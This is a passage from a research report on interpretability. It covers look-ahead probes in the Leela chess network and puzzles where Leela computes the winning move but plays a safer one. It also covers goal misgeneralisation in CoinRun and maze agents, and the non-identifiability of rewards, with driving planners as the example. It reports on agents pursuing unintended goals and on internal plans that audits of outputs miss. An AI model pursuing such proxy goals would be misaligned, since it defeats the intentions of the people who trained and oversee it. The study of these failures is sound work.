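The probe's accuracy on puzzles held back from training mostly rose through the layers and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The study's claim that a probe can predict the best move two turns ahead is based on this figure, but the figure covers only the square where the piece lands. A second probe of the same form predicts the square it comes from.

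These probes have about 49,000 weights, compared with 160 for the smallest Sokoban probes, so there is more reason to worry that they solve part of the puzzle themselves. To check, the researchers trained the same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, where it scored 15%. Blind guessing would score about 1.6%, so the probe learns something even when Leela is untrained. But most of the 92% comes from what Leela has learned.

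The puzzle selection also helped, because every puzzle in the set has an obvious reply and a follow-up that Leela would play, which made a nearly perfect score possible in principle. An ordinary middlegame position with five sensible replies would have no single third move to predict.

The chess probe also provides weaker evidence than the Sokoban probes, whose vectors could steer the agent onto a different route. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the chess probe's direction from the activations often harms Leela's play, but so do random changes. The team had no result showing that adding a vector could make Leela play a different move of their choice. The causal evidence for look-ahead in Leela therefore comes from patching and blocking attention, mostly by showing that these interventions stop Leela from finding the right move.

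### Looking further than the third move

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used the same network and similar tests to look for the fifth and seventh moves of a line. The count in "seven moves ahead" includes both players' moves and starts with the one Leela is about to make, so the seventh move is Leela's fourth.

For third and fifth moves, Cruz reused Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, though he gives slightly different thresholds for that set: 5% for the weak network's probability of the winning first move and 70% for the reply. For seventh moves, he built a new set of about 2,200 puzzles. Long puzzles are scarce, so he let the weak network give the winning first move a probability of up to 20% and no longer required the reply to be obvious to it.

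The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. In puzzles where the later moves all land on different squares, a probe's accuracy falls with each further move by Leela. For the seventh move, it is only slightly higher than on a network with random weights. Patching the seventh move's square has a small effect in most of the groups Cruz tested. He concludes that the seventh move is probably near the limit of Leela's look-ahead, a more cautious claim than "up to seven moves ahead".

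The new set may also make Leela's horizon look shorter than it is. The filter required Leela to give at least 50% probability to each of the first three moves, but had no such requirement for the fifth or seventh. In some of these puzzles, Leela might play a different seventh move on reaching that position, in which case the probe was tested on a move that the network would not be expected to represent.

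How much a future square matters also depends heavily on the kind of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. He numbered the squares in the order in which pieces reach them, so 11234 is a line where the first two moves land on one square and every later move lands on a new one. These are his results for the square of the fifth move:

| Pattern | What happens just before the fifth move | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
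|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece Leela has just moved | Strong |
| 11234 | The opponent moves somewhere new | Moderate |
| 11233 | The opponent moves to the square where Leela then captures | Barely any |

The order is the same for third moves but holds only partly for seventh moves, where the first two kinds of position give about the same result. Perhaps capturing a piece that has just arrived is such a natural move that Leela needs no special preparation for it, but Cruz doesn't test that.

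The head L12H12 is also involved in the longer lines. In some groups, it carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's, and in a few it does so weakly from the seventh. It responds to similar patterns of squares whether they occur at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances. Some groups don't fit Cruz's hypothesis. In pattern 12334, for instance, the head mainly carries information from the third move's square, although the hypothesis predicts the fifth.

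L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more in longer lines that don't. For three-move puzzles in which the opponent replies on a new square, Cruz found no single head with a strong effect. Averaging over all positions would have obscured these differences. The same could easily happen with a driving planner if an investigator pooled merges, junctions and parked cars.

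Cruz's probes also decoded the opponent's moves from Leela's activations, with high accuracy in some puzzles, so the activations contain information about the replies. Patching the squares of those moves still had no strong direct effect, and it remains unclear whether or how the network uses that information.

### Whether Leela compares futures

Jenner and colleagues say "look-ahead" rather than "search" because they tested only one line of play per puzzle. A network could follow one promising line and, if it fails, fall back on a safe-looking move without exploring where that move leads.

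To test whether Leela compares alternative lines of play, Cruz selected puzzles in which it gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves. After each first move, one reply and one follow-up each had to receive at least 70%. Leela's four moves all had to land on different squares so that patching could tell them apart. He also left out puzzles whose best line was checkmate, since Leela treats those differently. Out of 4,062,423 puzzles, 609 met the conditions, and the four groups for which he reports results contain between 36 and 111 each.

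For the two lines, A and B, patching the landing square of B's first move consistently made Leela more likely to choose A, and patching the landing square of B's third move often did too. Both results also held with A and B swapped. Damaging information about where line B leads therefore pushes Leela towards line A.

This is real evidence that Leela represents two futures at once, but it is weaker evidence that it compares them. Leela's move probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anything that lowers one raises the others. Suppose A and B each have 45% and all other moves share 10%. If a patch halves the weight behind B and does nothing to A, then A's probability rises to

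$$\frac{0.45}{0.45 + 0.225 + 0.10} \approx 0.58.$$

The network could thus follow each line separately, write a score for each on the square of its first move, and compare the scores only in the final step, which turns them into probabilities. Cruz's results for L12H12 suggest something like this, since in these puzzles the head carried information from the third move to the first within each line but apparently not between lines.

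Even this arrangement would count as search, provided that each score reflects how well its line would turn out. Every chess network ranks its moves at the end, but Leela's ranking depends on information about the move it would play two turns later, which suggests search. Researchers traced the competition between two routes in the Sokoban agent to particular weights, but nobody has done the same for competing lines in Leela.

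An unpublished test avoids the problem that move probabilities must add up to one by using a separate output, Leela's estimate of its chances of winning, drawing and losing. Jenner told Filan about trying a few positions in which either of two first moves would start a forced checkmate. The estimated chance of winning stayed high when the team interfered with one of the moves, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the sum of the two separate effects. One would expect this result if the network takes the better of two options.

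Two independent signals feeding an output that levels off near certainty might also produce the same result. Jenner said the team had briefly tried the test on a few puzzles but hadn't found an easy way to collect enough positions for a proper experiment.

In the published version of the study, Jenner and colleagues repeated the main tests on Leela's estimate of its chances of winning. The results were broadly the same as for its choice of move, probably because both outputs share nearly all of the network. The findings are therefore less likely to be a quirk of how Leela scores individual moves.

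### Two possible procedures, and a third explanation

Neither study explains how Leela's look-ahead works. Jenner described two possibilities to Filan. Leela might start from a favorable outcome, such as a checkmate with the rook on h4, and search for a move that prepares it. Or it might take each possible first move, work out good follow-ups, and evaluate the move by the positions they lead to. Both procedures would store important information on h4 and move it to g6.

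The difference matters to anyone looking for an aim inside the network. If Leela starts from an attractive future position, the network should contain a representation of that target position, which an investigator could try to change. If it evaluates each move by its follow-ups, there may be no target to find, because the network may only rate the positions that those follow-ups produce.

A commenter on Jenner's post argued that Leela may do neither, and may instead have learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. It could have learned in training that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. Recognising that pattern would also require information about where the rook can go, so patching h4 would disrupt it too.

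Cruz found that the head L12H12 responds to similar patterns at different distances. This makes it somewhat less likely that Leela memorised many unrelated patterns, because a network that had memorised each combination separately would probably not reuse the same head. But Cruz accepts that he can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. He suggests testing Leela on positions unlikely to have appeared in its training, or on chess with slightly different rules. This would be a better test, because memorised patterns should fail there while a general procedure should still work.

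Leela can also represent a line without playing it. Cruz found that L12H12 still favours the squares of the best line in puzzles where Leela chooses a different move, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concerns positions where Leela finds the solution internally but doesn't play it.

Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines of play, but he thinks it quite unlikely that the network contains an explicit, compact representation of its goal that someone could swap for another. He thinks any search in Leela would be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics, and could work without representing the goal of winning anywhere. This is his expectation as an expert, since the team didn't look for such a representation.

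## Checking whether the network acts on what it has worked out

Jenner and colleagues tested only puzzles that Leela solves. When Leela plays the wrong move, it may have missed the winning line, or it may have found the line and played something else. In the second case, an investigator could decode the plan correctly and still predict the wrong move.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such cases by reading off the move Leela ranks highest at each layer. They have since added tests of why the right move loses out to another, and renamed the study *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

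### Reading a move at every layer

Their method is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total of activations, and an output step turns the final total into probabilities. The logit lens applies the output step to the total after a middle layer, which shows what the network would output if the remaining layers added nothing.

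Leela needs an adapted version, because each of its layers also rescales the total after adding to it. Every layer does this twice, once for attention and once for a second component that works on each square separately. Each time, it computes

$$h_{\text{new}} = \text{LayerNorm}\big(\alpha\,h + F(h)\big),$$

where $h$ is the running total at a square, $F(h)$ is the new contribution, $\alpha$ is a constant of about 2.34 and LayerNorm is the rescaling. To read layer $k$, Sandmann and colleagues set $F(h)$ to zero in every layer after $k$ but keep the rescaling, so that the activations reach the output step in roughly the form it expects.

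Some versions of the lens train a small translator for each layer to match the network's final output. The team was looking for disagreements between the middle layers and the output, which such a translator would tend to hide.

To check that the readings mean something, they had the layers play chess against each other. They number the 15 layers from 0, so layer 13 is the second-to-last.

| Where the move comes from | Playing strength (Elo) |
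|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

The rating rises at every layer, which would be very unlikely if the readings were mostly noise. But on 10,000 positions from engine games, the early layers' ranking of the moves correlated negatively with the final ranking, and the correlation stayed low until about layer 12. A reading from the middle of the network therefore poorly predicts what Leela will play.

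### A checkmate that loses in the last layer

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the right first move ranks top at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In one example, Black can force mate in two: the queen captures on f1 with check, White replies, and Black mates. Every other move leaves Black losing. These are the probabilities for the winning capture and for the two moves that finish highest, both of them queen retreats:

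| Layer | Queen takes on f1 (%) | Queen to c8 (%) | Queen to d7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 66.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 11 | 60.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 88.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 13 | 30.6 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Final output | 5.8 | 37.0 | 24.7 |

The winning capture leads at every layer from 0 to 13. Layer 0 gives 98% of its probability to the queen's four possible captures, so it seems to favour queen captures in general, and the early lead is not evidence of a calculated checkmate. Layer 12 is more interesting because the winning capture has risen to 88% while the other three have fallen to about 6% combined.

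The preferred move can also change several times in puzzles that Leela solves. In one, a knight sacrifice leads at layer 6, falls behind a queen check and later a rook move, and finishes at 87.5%. With so many layers to read, some puzzles will count as forgotten only because a weak early layer favored the right move by chance. The lens alone can't show that Leela looked ahead in these puzzles.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

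The team therefore repeated the patching, attention and probe tests on forgotten puzzles. They filtered the Lichess collection much as Jenner and colleagues had, but kept positions where the right move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output. They also required Leela to assign more than 50% probability to each of its later moves in the winning line, to ensure that it could play the rest of the line once given the first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, with 23,601 solved ones for comparison.

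Patching worked on 5,597 of the forgotten puzzles. As in solved puzzles, the squares where the first and third moves land had much larger effects than other squares. The team counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. By that measure, it was present in 85.9% of the puzzles, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

They then removed the single attention weight in the head L12H12 that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than 10% of forgotten puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5. Jenner and colleagues reported the same result for solved puzzles. In the mate-in-two example, the probability of the right move dropped from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 61.6% of the puzzles, removing this one weight did more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 weights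 combined.

On the forgotten set, a probe predicted the landing square of the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Some of that gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves, since probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten set.

These tests show that Leela represents the winning line and that the representation affects the right move's probability. They don't yet show that the right move led *because* of look-ahead. For that, the team took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move was still on top at layer 13, and checked how often different cuts knocked it off the top:

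| Attention weights removed | Right move loses the lead at layer 13 (%) |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead weight in L12H12 | 29.9 |
| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8 |
| The look-ahead weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4 |
| The strongest other weight in each of those two heads | 7.5 |

L13H3 is one of the extra heads that Cruz identified, and it partly backs up L12H12. Sandmann and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds because the information can also travel by other routes. Even so, the right move keeps its lead in more than half of these puzzles after both cuts. In some of them, a simpler preference for checks and captures may explain that lead.

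### What the network's own evaluation shows

In the mate-in-two position, Leela's separate estimate of Black's winning chances is only 1.4%. After the queen capture, the network's estimate for the new board is 99.8%.

The pattern is similar, though less extreme, across the forgotten set. Leela's average estimated chance of winning rises from 21.6% at the puzzle position to 75.6% after the right move. In 97.0% of the puzzles, Leela rates the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it chose.

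Sandmann and colleagues conclude that Leela computes the correct solution but doesn't use it. The low estimate at the puzzle position fits a somewhat weaker claim, that Leela represents the winning moves without fully evaluating them as winning. Under that claim, the network would have formed a plan but failed to evaluate it properly, which are two of Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning. The patching tests can't distinguish the two claims, because they measure whether information about the line matters, not how highly the network rates it.

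The estimate also agrees with what Leela plays. If $V(s)$ is the value of position $s$ and $\pi(m)$ is the probability of move $m$, a consistent network should satisfy

$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s \text{ after } m).$$

On forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side comes to a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. An auditor who compared Leela's forecast with its choice of move would find nothing wrong. The auditor would see the conflict only by looking in the middle layers, or by trying the other move and running the network again.

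### Safer moves in the late layers

The right move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, but Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. This suggested to the team that the late layers favour safety. They measured this with the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a leading chess engine. Each hand-written term scores one property of a position, such as how exposed a king is.

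For each legal move $m$, let $\Delta c_m$ be the change that the move makes to a term $c$. A layer's preference for that term is the average change, weighted by the probabilities $\pi_\ell(m)$ that the lens reads at layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m.$$

Suppose a layer gives 60% to a move that improves the king's safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn and 40% to a move that worsens it by 10. The layer's preference for king safety is then $0.6 \times 20 - 0.4 \times 10 = 8$ hundredths of a pawn.

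On 10,000 positions from engine games, the early and middle layers gave more weight to moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the weight shifted towards moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. These are ordinary positions, so the shift is general and doesn't depend on how the team selected the puzzles.

### Steering against the preference

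A shift that happens in the same layers as the forgetting may not cause it. To test that, Sandmann and colleagues worked out how a small change in a layer's activations would alter the final output's preference for one of these terms. Averaging over 10,000 game positions and all 64 squares gave them a single direction $v$, a list of 768 numbers scaled to length 1. They then added a multiple of it at every square:

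$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,v.$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations at that layer, and $\alpha$ now stands for the strength of the push. The best setting was $\alpha = -0.5$ at layer 13, using the direction for reducing the opponent's threats. This change is large, half the average length of the activations, so the team also tried 50 random directions with the same choice of strengths.

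On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above the share solved with random directions. The team chose the steering strength on one half of the puzzles and scored it on the other half, over 200 random splits. When they also chose the term and layer this way, they got one of the four safety-related terms in every split, and the opponent's threats at layer 13 in 180 of the 200.

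With the same setting, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set and 71.7% of the separate forgotten set, which played no part in choosing the setting. The overall score on the general set is a fairer test than the 71.7% because it also counts the puzzles that steering made Leela fail. Without steering, Leela fails every puzzle in the forgotten set by definition, so steering could only help there.

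One objection is that steering simply makes Leela more aggressive, which helps on puzzles. With steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so at least part of the gain comes from something other than restoring a correct answer that later layers had overridden.

The team has two replies to this. They measured how well each term separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves, and found that this separation explains only part of how well steering works. Steering also worked clearly better than the separation would predict for three of the four safety-related terms, and slightly better for the fourth, king safety.

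The second reply is more persuasive. Steering towards exposing the opponent's king works nearly as well at layer 2 as the best setting does at layer 13. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this steering recovered, the right move's probability stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. If steering had worked by helping Leela find better attacks, the gain should have appeared earlier.

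A late preference for safety therefore seems to cause forgetting, though it is probably not the only cause. In more than half of the 8,648 puzzles, the right move had already lost its lead by layer 13, before the final layer. Nobody has traced the preference to particular weights, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for the competition between routes in Sokoban. Stockfish's terms only approximate whatever Leela represents, and they score the board immediately after the move, when a sound sacrifice can still look like a blunder.

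### Whether training asked for the safe move

Leela might play safe because of how it was trained. It is trained to match the results of a search, so if the search also chose the quiet move in these positions, the late layers would be doing what they were trained to do.

To find out, Sandmann and colleagues ran every puzzle through the search used in Leela's training, with the original settings. The search tries out lines of play and returns to promising moves more often. The share of visits each move receives becomes the training target.

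| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Training target for the right move, mean (%) | 93.1 | 95.3 |
| Probability at layer 13, median (%) | 26.2 | 46.9 |
| Probability in the final output, median (%) | 15.9 | 79.5 |
| Layer 13 closer to the target than the final output (% of puzzles) | 77.5 | 7.3 |

The target puts nearly all its weight on the right move even in forgotten puzzles, and the right move is its top choice in 99.4% of them. By the standard that training used, the quiet move is a mistake. This places the fault in the network and not in its objective. (The last row is less informative than it looks, because the team sorted the puzzles by whether the final output was right.)

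These positions most likely never came up in training, so the network was never corrected on them. Safe moves probably matched the target well in the positions that did come up, and the network then applied the same preference where it was wrong. Training on more positions of this kind might fix that, but a different objective might not.

The preference is also part of a final layer that improves play by about 600 Elo points over layer 13, so removing that layer would make Leela a much worse player.

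In normal play, the engine's external search corrects most of these errors, but a network that acts without search has no such correction. The engine plays the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it can examine eight positions, and in 99.1% when it can examine 2,048.

### Reading the aims of a planner

In forgotten puzzles, a preference for safety affects Leela's choice of move late in the network, and the look-ahead tests don't detect it. Someone who decoded the look-ahead would see a winning line and might wrongly conclude that Leela was about to play it.

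A driving planner could fail in the same way. Its middle layers might favour braking for a stopped van, while its last layers favour holding speed because that was right in almost every recording. Alpamayo's collisions with obstacles that a probe could detect would fit this pattern. But Cercola and colleagues decoded only the obstacle, not a plan to stop, so the resemblance may be superficial.

A rule applied after the network can also discard a plan. Waymo's research planner samples 128 paths and favours the one closest on average to all the others. If the only safe path had a probability of 5.8%, as the queen capture did, it would appear about seven times in the sample, and the rule would usually choose a more common path instead.

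Nobody knows how often this happens in driving, and the chess figures can't be used to estimate it. The team ran its causal tests on one network, although the lens also showed forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks. Puzzles are also unusual positions, each chosen because it has one winning move, often a sacrifice. Even among puzzles, forgetting is fairly rare. The steering results imply that about 450 of the 10,000 general puzzles were forgotten, while another 700 were not solved at any layer.

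## Separating a goal from what usually accompanies it

Decoding a plan doesn't reveal the plan's goal, even if the network carries it out. Suppose a planner changes lanes 400 metres before an exit. It might do so to reach its destination, or because most cars in its training recordings changed lanes there. When Bush and colleagues steered the Sokoban agent onto longer routes, every successful run still ended with the boxes on the targets. To learn which of two things a network aims at, an investigator needs a case where achieving one doesn't also achieve the other.

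### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) built such a case from CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by touching a coin, which is worth 10. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin sat at the right end, next to a wall. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach.

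The trained agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, though it still avoided the obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays capable in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the intended one. The reward was correct throughout, but it didn't distinguish getting the coin from going right, because the two always coincided in training.

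Counting coins is a poor way to detect the problem, because an agent that just runs right will touch many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They think the small difference may be because the agent is good at avoiding hazards. In one level, they found the agent jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent.

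"Go right" is only a guess about the agent's goal, because the agent might instead have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines its title term by behaviour alone. Under this definition, an agent has misgeneralised if it could achieve the intended goal in the new setting but its behaviour fits some other goal. The paper states that the agent needn't represent any goal internally, and that several goals may fit the same behaviour.

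In one example, an agent must visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a partner often showed it the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. A planner that had learned to follow the car in front might make a similar mistake behind a driver who runs a red light.

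### How rarely the two can come apart in training

A few counterexamples in training can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, though later experiments show that 2% isn't always enough.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes agents trained to find cheese in mazes where it usually lay in the top-left corner. With ordinary training, the agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese lay elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training mazes. In another set of mazes, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in about 1% of the training mazes was enough to stop agents from heading for the dish instead of the cheese.

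They also prove why rare counterexamples can fail. Scale the score for each level to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels where pursuing the wrong goal can lose points. In the remaining levels, the wrong goal leads to perfect play, so an agent that always pursues it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops once the average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and

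$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

then training may produce that agent. With counterexamples in 1% of levels, the wrong goal costs at most 0.01 points per level. The theorem only shows that this outcome is possible, but the maze experiments show that it happens.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by training on levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese lies outside the corner, so training returns to those levels more often. In the corner mazes, every version of this method worked when only 1% of levels were counterexamples. In a harder game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best achievable score from experience.

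The method needs a simulator that can produce the rare situations and a reward that is correct in them. A planner trained only by behaviour cloning has neither, and the recordings it learns from may contain very few scenes where the goal its developers want and a habit that usually goes with it would lead to different actions.

### Finding the cheese inside a maze network

These experiments infer a goal from what the agent does. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal inside a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network has 3.5 million parameters and receives a picture of the maze. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

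The team first studied the agent's behaviour in 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them and went towards the corner in many of the rest.

They then looked about halfway through the network, where it has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid corresponding to the maze. By moving the cheese and watching the activations, they found 11 channels that were active at the cheese's location. They tested these channels with activation patching, replacing their activations with those from a different maze. If the channels convey only where the cheese is, the patch should affect the network's behavior only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze.

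Across 200 mazes, substituting activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the split in 40% of cases. Substituting activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. The channels therefore mostly convey the cheese's location, but they must also convey something else.

An appendix reports a stricter test, which averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

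| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place (%) | Cheese in a random place (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The cheese's location matters only for the cheese channels, as expected. But most of these channels' effect remains when the location stays the same. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker support than they would expect if the channels conveyed only location.

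### Moving it

Mini and colleagues set a single activation out of 32,768, located in cheese channel 55, to a large positive value. The agent then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

To measure how reliably this works, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn, and computed the probability that the agent would take the shortest path there. For a path of $n$ moves with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, their score is

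$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n},$$

which is an average probability per move. On 13 × 13 mazes, the mean score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Choosing at random among the agent's five actions would score 0.2.

These scores are per-move probabilities, not success rates. At 0.647 per move, the agent would follow a ten-move path without deviating only about 1.3% of the time ($0.647^{10} \approx 0.013$). It could still reach the target after a wrong turn, so that figure understates its success, but the edit gives only partial control. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

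Channel 55 meets this report's definition of a goal representation, because it stands for a place the agent steers toward and changing it redirects the agent. It may still be closer to perception than to motivation. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during play made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese.

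If the vector controlled how strongly the agent pursued cheese, adding it should have had some effect. The results fit better with the vector marking where the cheese is, and later layers using that marker to choose a direction. The edits moved the marker, but they didn't show why later layers steer the agent toward it, or make those layers steer it toward something else.

The same difficulty could arise with a driving planner. Shifting the activations that encode a cyclist's position might change how the car steers, but so would moving the cyclist. Either change could affect both a planner that protects cyclists and one that merely follows whatever is ahead.

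### The pull of the corner

The maze agent is hard to describe as having one goal. Mini and colleagues could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. They used three distances: from the cheese to the top-right corner, and from the point where the routes split to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The agent was more likely to reach cheese near the split or the corner.

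The agent's tendency to go to the top-right corner also limited the edits. It was harder to steer towards targets far from the path to that corner. When the team copied in activations from mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent usually went to the top right anyway, much as it often does when real cheese is in an awkward place.

One could still describe all this as a single goal. Perhaps the agent values both the cheese and the corner and gives up whichever is too far away. An agent that made that trade-off well would count only steps, because it can't walk through walls. But Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for steps, which suggests that the agent responds to cheese that merely looks close.

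This evidence is rather weak. Leaving out straight-line distance lowered prediction accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. In 13 related networks, the estimated effect of straight-line distance was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one. The effects of the other two distances had the same sign in all 13.

Some evidence also suggests that the two tendencies have separate mechanisms. A second vector strengthened the pull of the corner. In the example shown, adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once.

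### Many rewards for one way of driving

Watching the maze agent for longer would not necessarily reveal what it values. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out an agent's reward from its behaviour, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why the answer is never unique. A reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. Two rewards may also produce the same behaviour in every situation the observer has seen but different behaviour in others.

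Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist in a narrow lane, and slows down. Passing would gain a little time, but it would take the car within half a metre of the cyclist, over the centre line, and too close to the road user ahead. Consider three planners that each give 1 point for passing and subtract 5 for one thing:

- The first subtracts 5 for coming close to a cyclist.
- The second subtracts 5 for crossing the centre line.
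- The third subtracts 5 for closing the gap to whatever is ahead.

Each of the three planners scores passing at $1 - 5 = -4$ and staying behind at 0, so all three slow down. In a slightly wider lane, where the car could squeeze past without crossing the line, the second planner would pass the cyclist from half a metre away.

A different street would expose that planner, but some of the ambiguity goes deeper. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states a result from earlier work for agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. Such agents choose better actions more often, but not always. Let $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ be the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ at step $t$. The rewards that make this behaviour optimal are exactly those of the form

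$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu_{t+1}(s')] + \nu_t(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. The function $\nu$ can assign any number to any situation at any step, as long as it is zero at the end. Each choice of $\nu$ gives exactly one reward function, and $\nu$ is then the agent's value function. There are infinitely many choices of $\nu$, so even perfect knowledge of the behaviour is consistent with infinitely many reward functions.

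For example, suppose the car slows behind the cyclist with probability 0.9 and keeps its speed with probability 0.1. If it slows, it will be behind the cyclist a moment later, and if it doesn't, it will be alongside. Take $\gamma = 1$ and $\nu_t(s) = 0.105$, which cancels $\log 0.9$. Setting $\nu$ to zero in both later situations gives the first reward in this table, and setting it to $-2.2$ alongside the cyclist gives the second:

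| | Slowing now | Keeping speed now | Extra reward for any action alongside the cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 0 | −2.2 | 0 |
| Second reward | 0 | 0 | −2.2 |

The first reward penalises keeping speed, and the second penalises being next to the cyclist. Both produce the same driving, with the same probability for each action, so no number of recordings from this street could distinguish them.

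*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a related limit for agents that always take a best action. Even someone who knows every best action in every situation can narrow the possible rewards only to those that share those best actions.

Observing behaviour under different dynamics can narrow the set of rewards that might explain it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that the optimal behaviour under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics determines the reward up to a constant. In driving, these might be the dynamics of a dry road and an icy one. But the result requires behaviour that is optimal for the same reward in both conditions. A planner trained mostly on dry roads may drive badly on ice, and an observer could mistake its lack of skill for a preference.

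### What internal evidence can add

Looking inside the network can distinguish between explanations that predict the same driving on every available street. If the planner represents the cyclist and the centre line in different activations, an investigator can change one without changing the other, creating a combination that the recordings don't contain. A change in speed would then show which one the planner was responding to, but not why.

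Internal evidence might also seem to solve the problem of the unknown $\nu$. The formula gives a single reward once the behaviour and the value function are known. Many reinforcement learning networks have an output trained to estimate value, so an investigator could read $\nu$ from that output and calculate the reward.

The CoinRun agent shows why this can fail. Langosco and colleagues averaged its value output over 950 images and found that it was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, while the coin made no discernible difference. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, the value peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going. The value output had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned to go right. Combining them in the formula would give a reward that matches neither part. The Sokoban agent has a similar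 mismatch, since its value output probably reflects route length but its choice of route doesn't.

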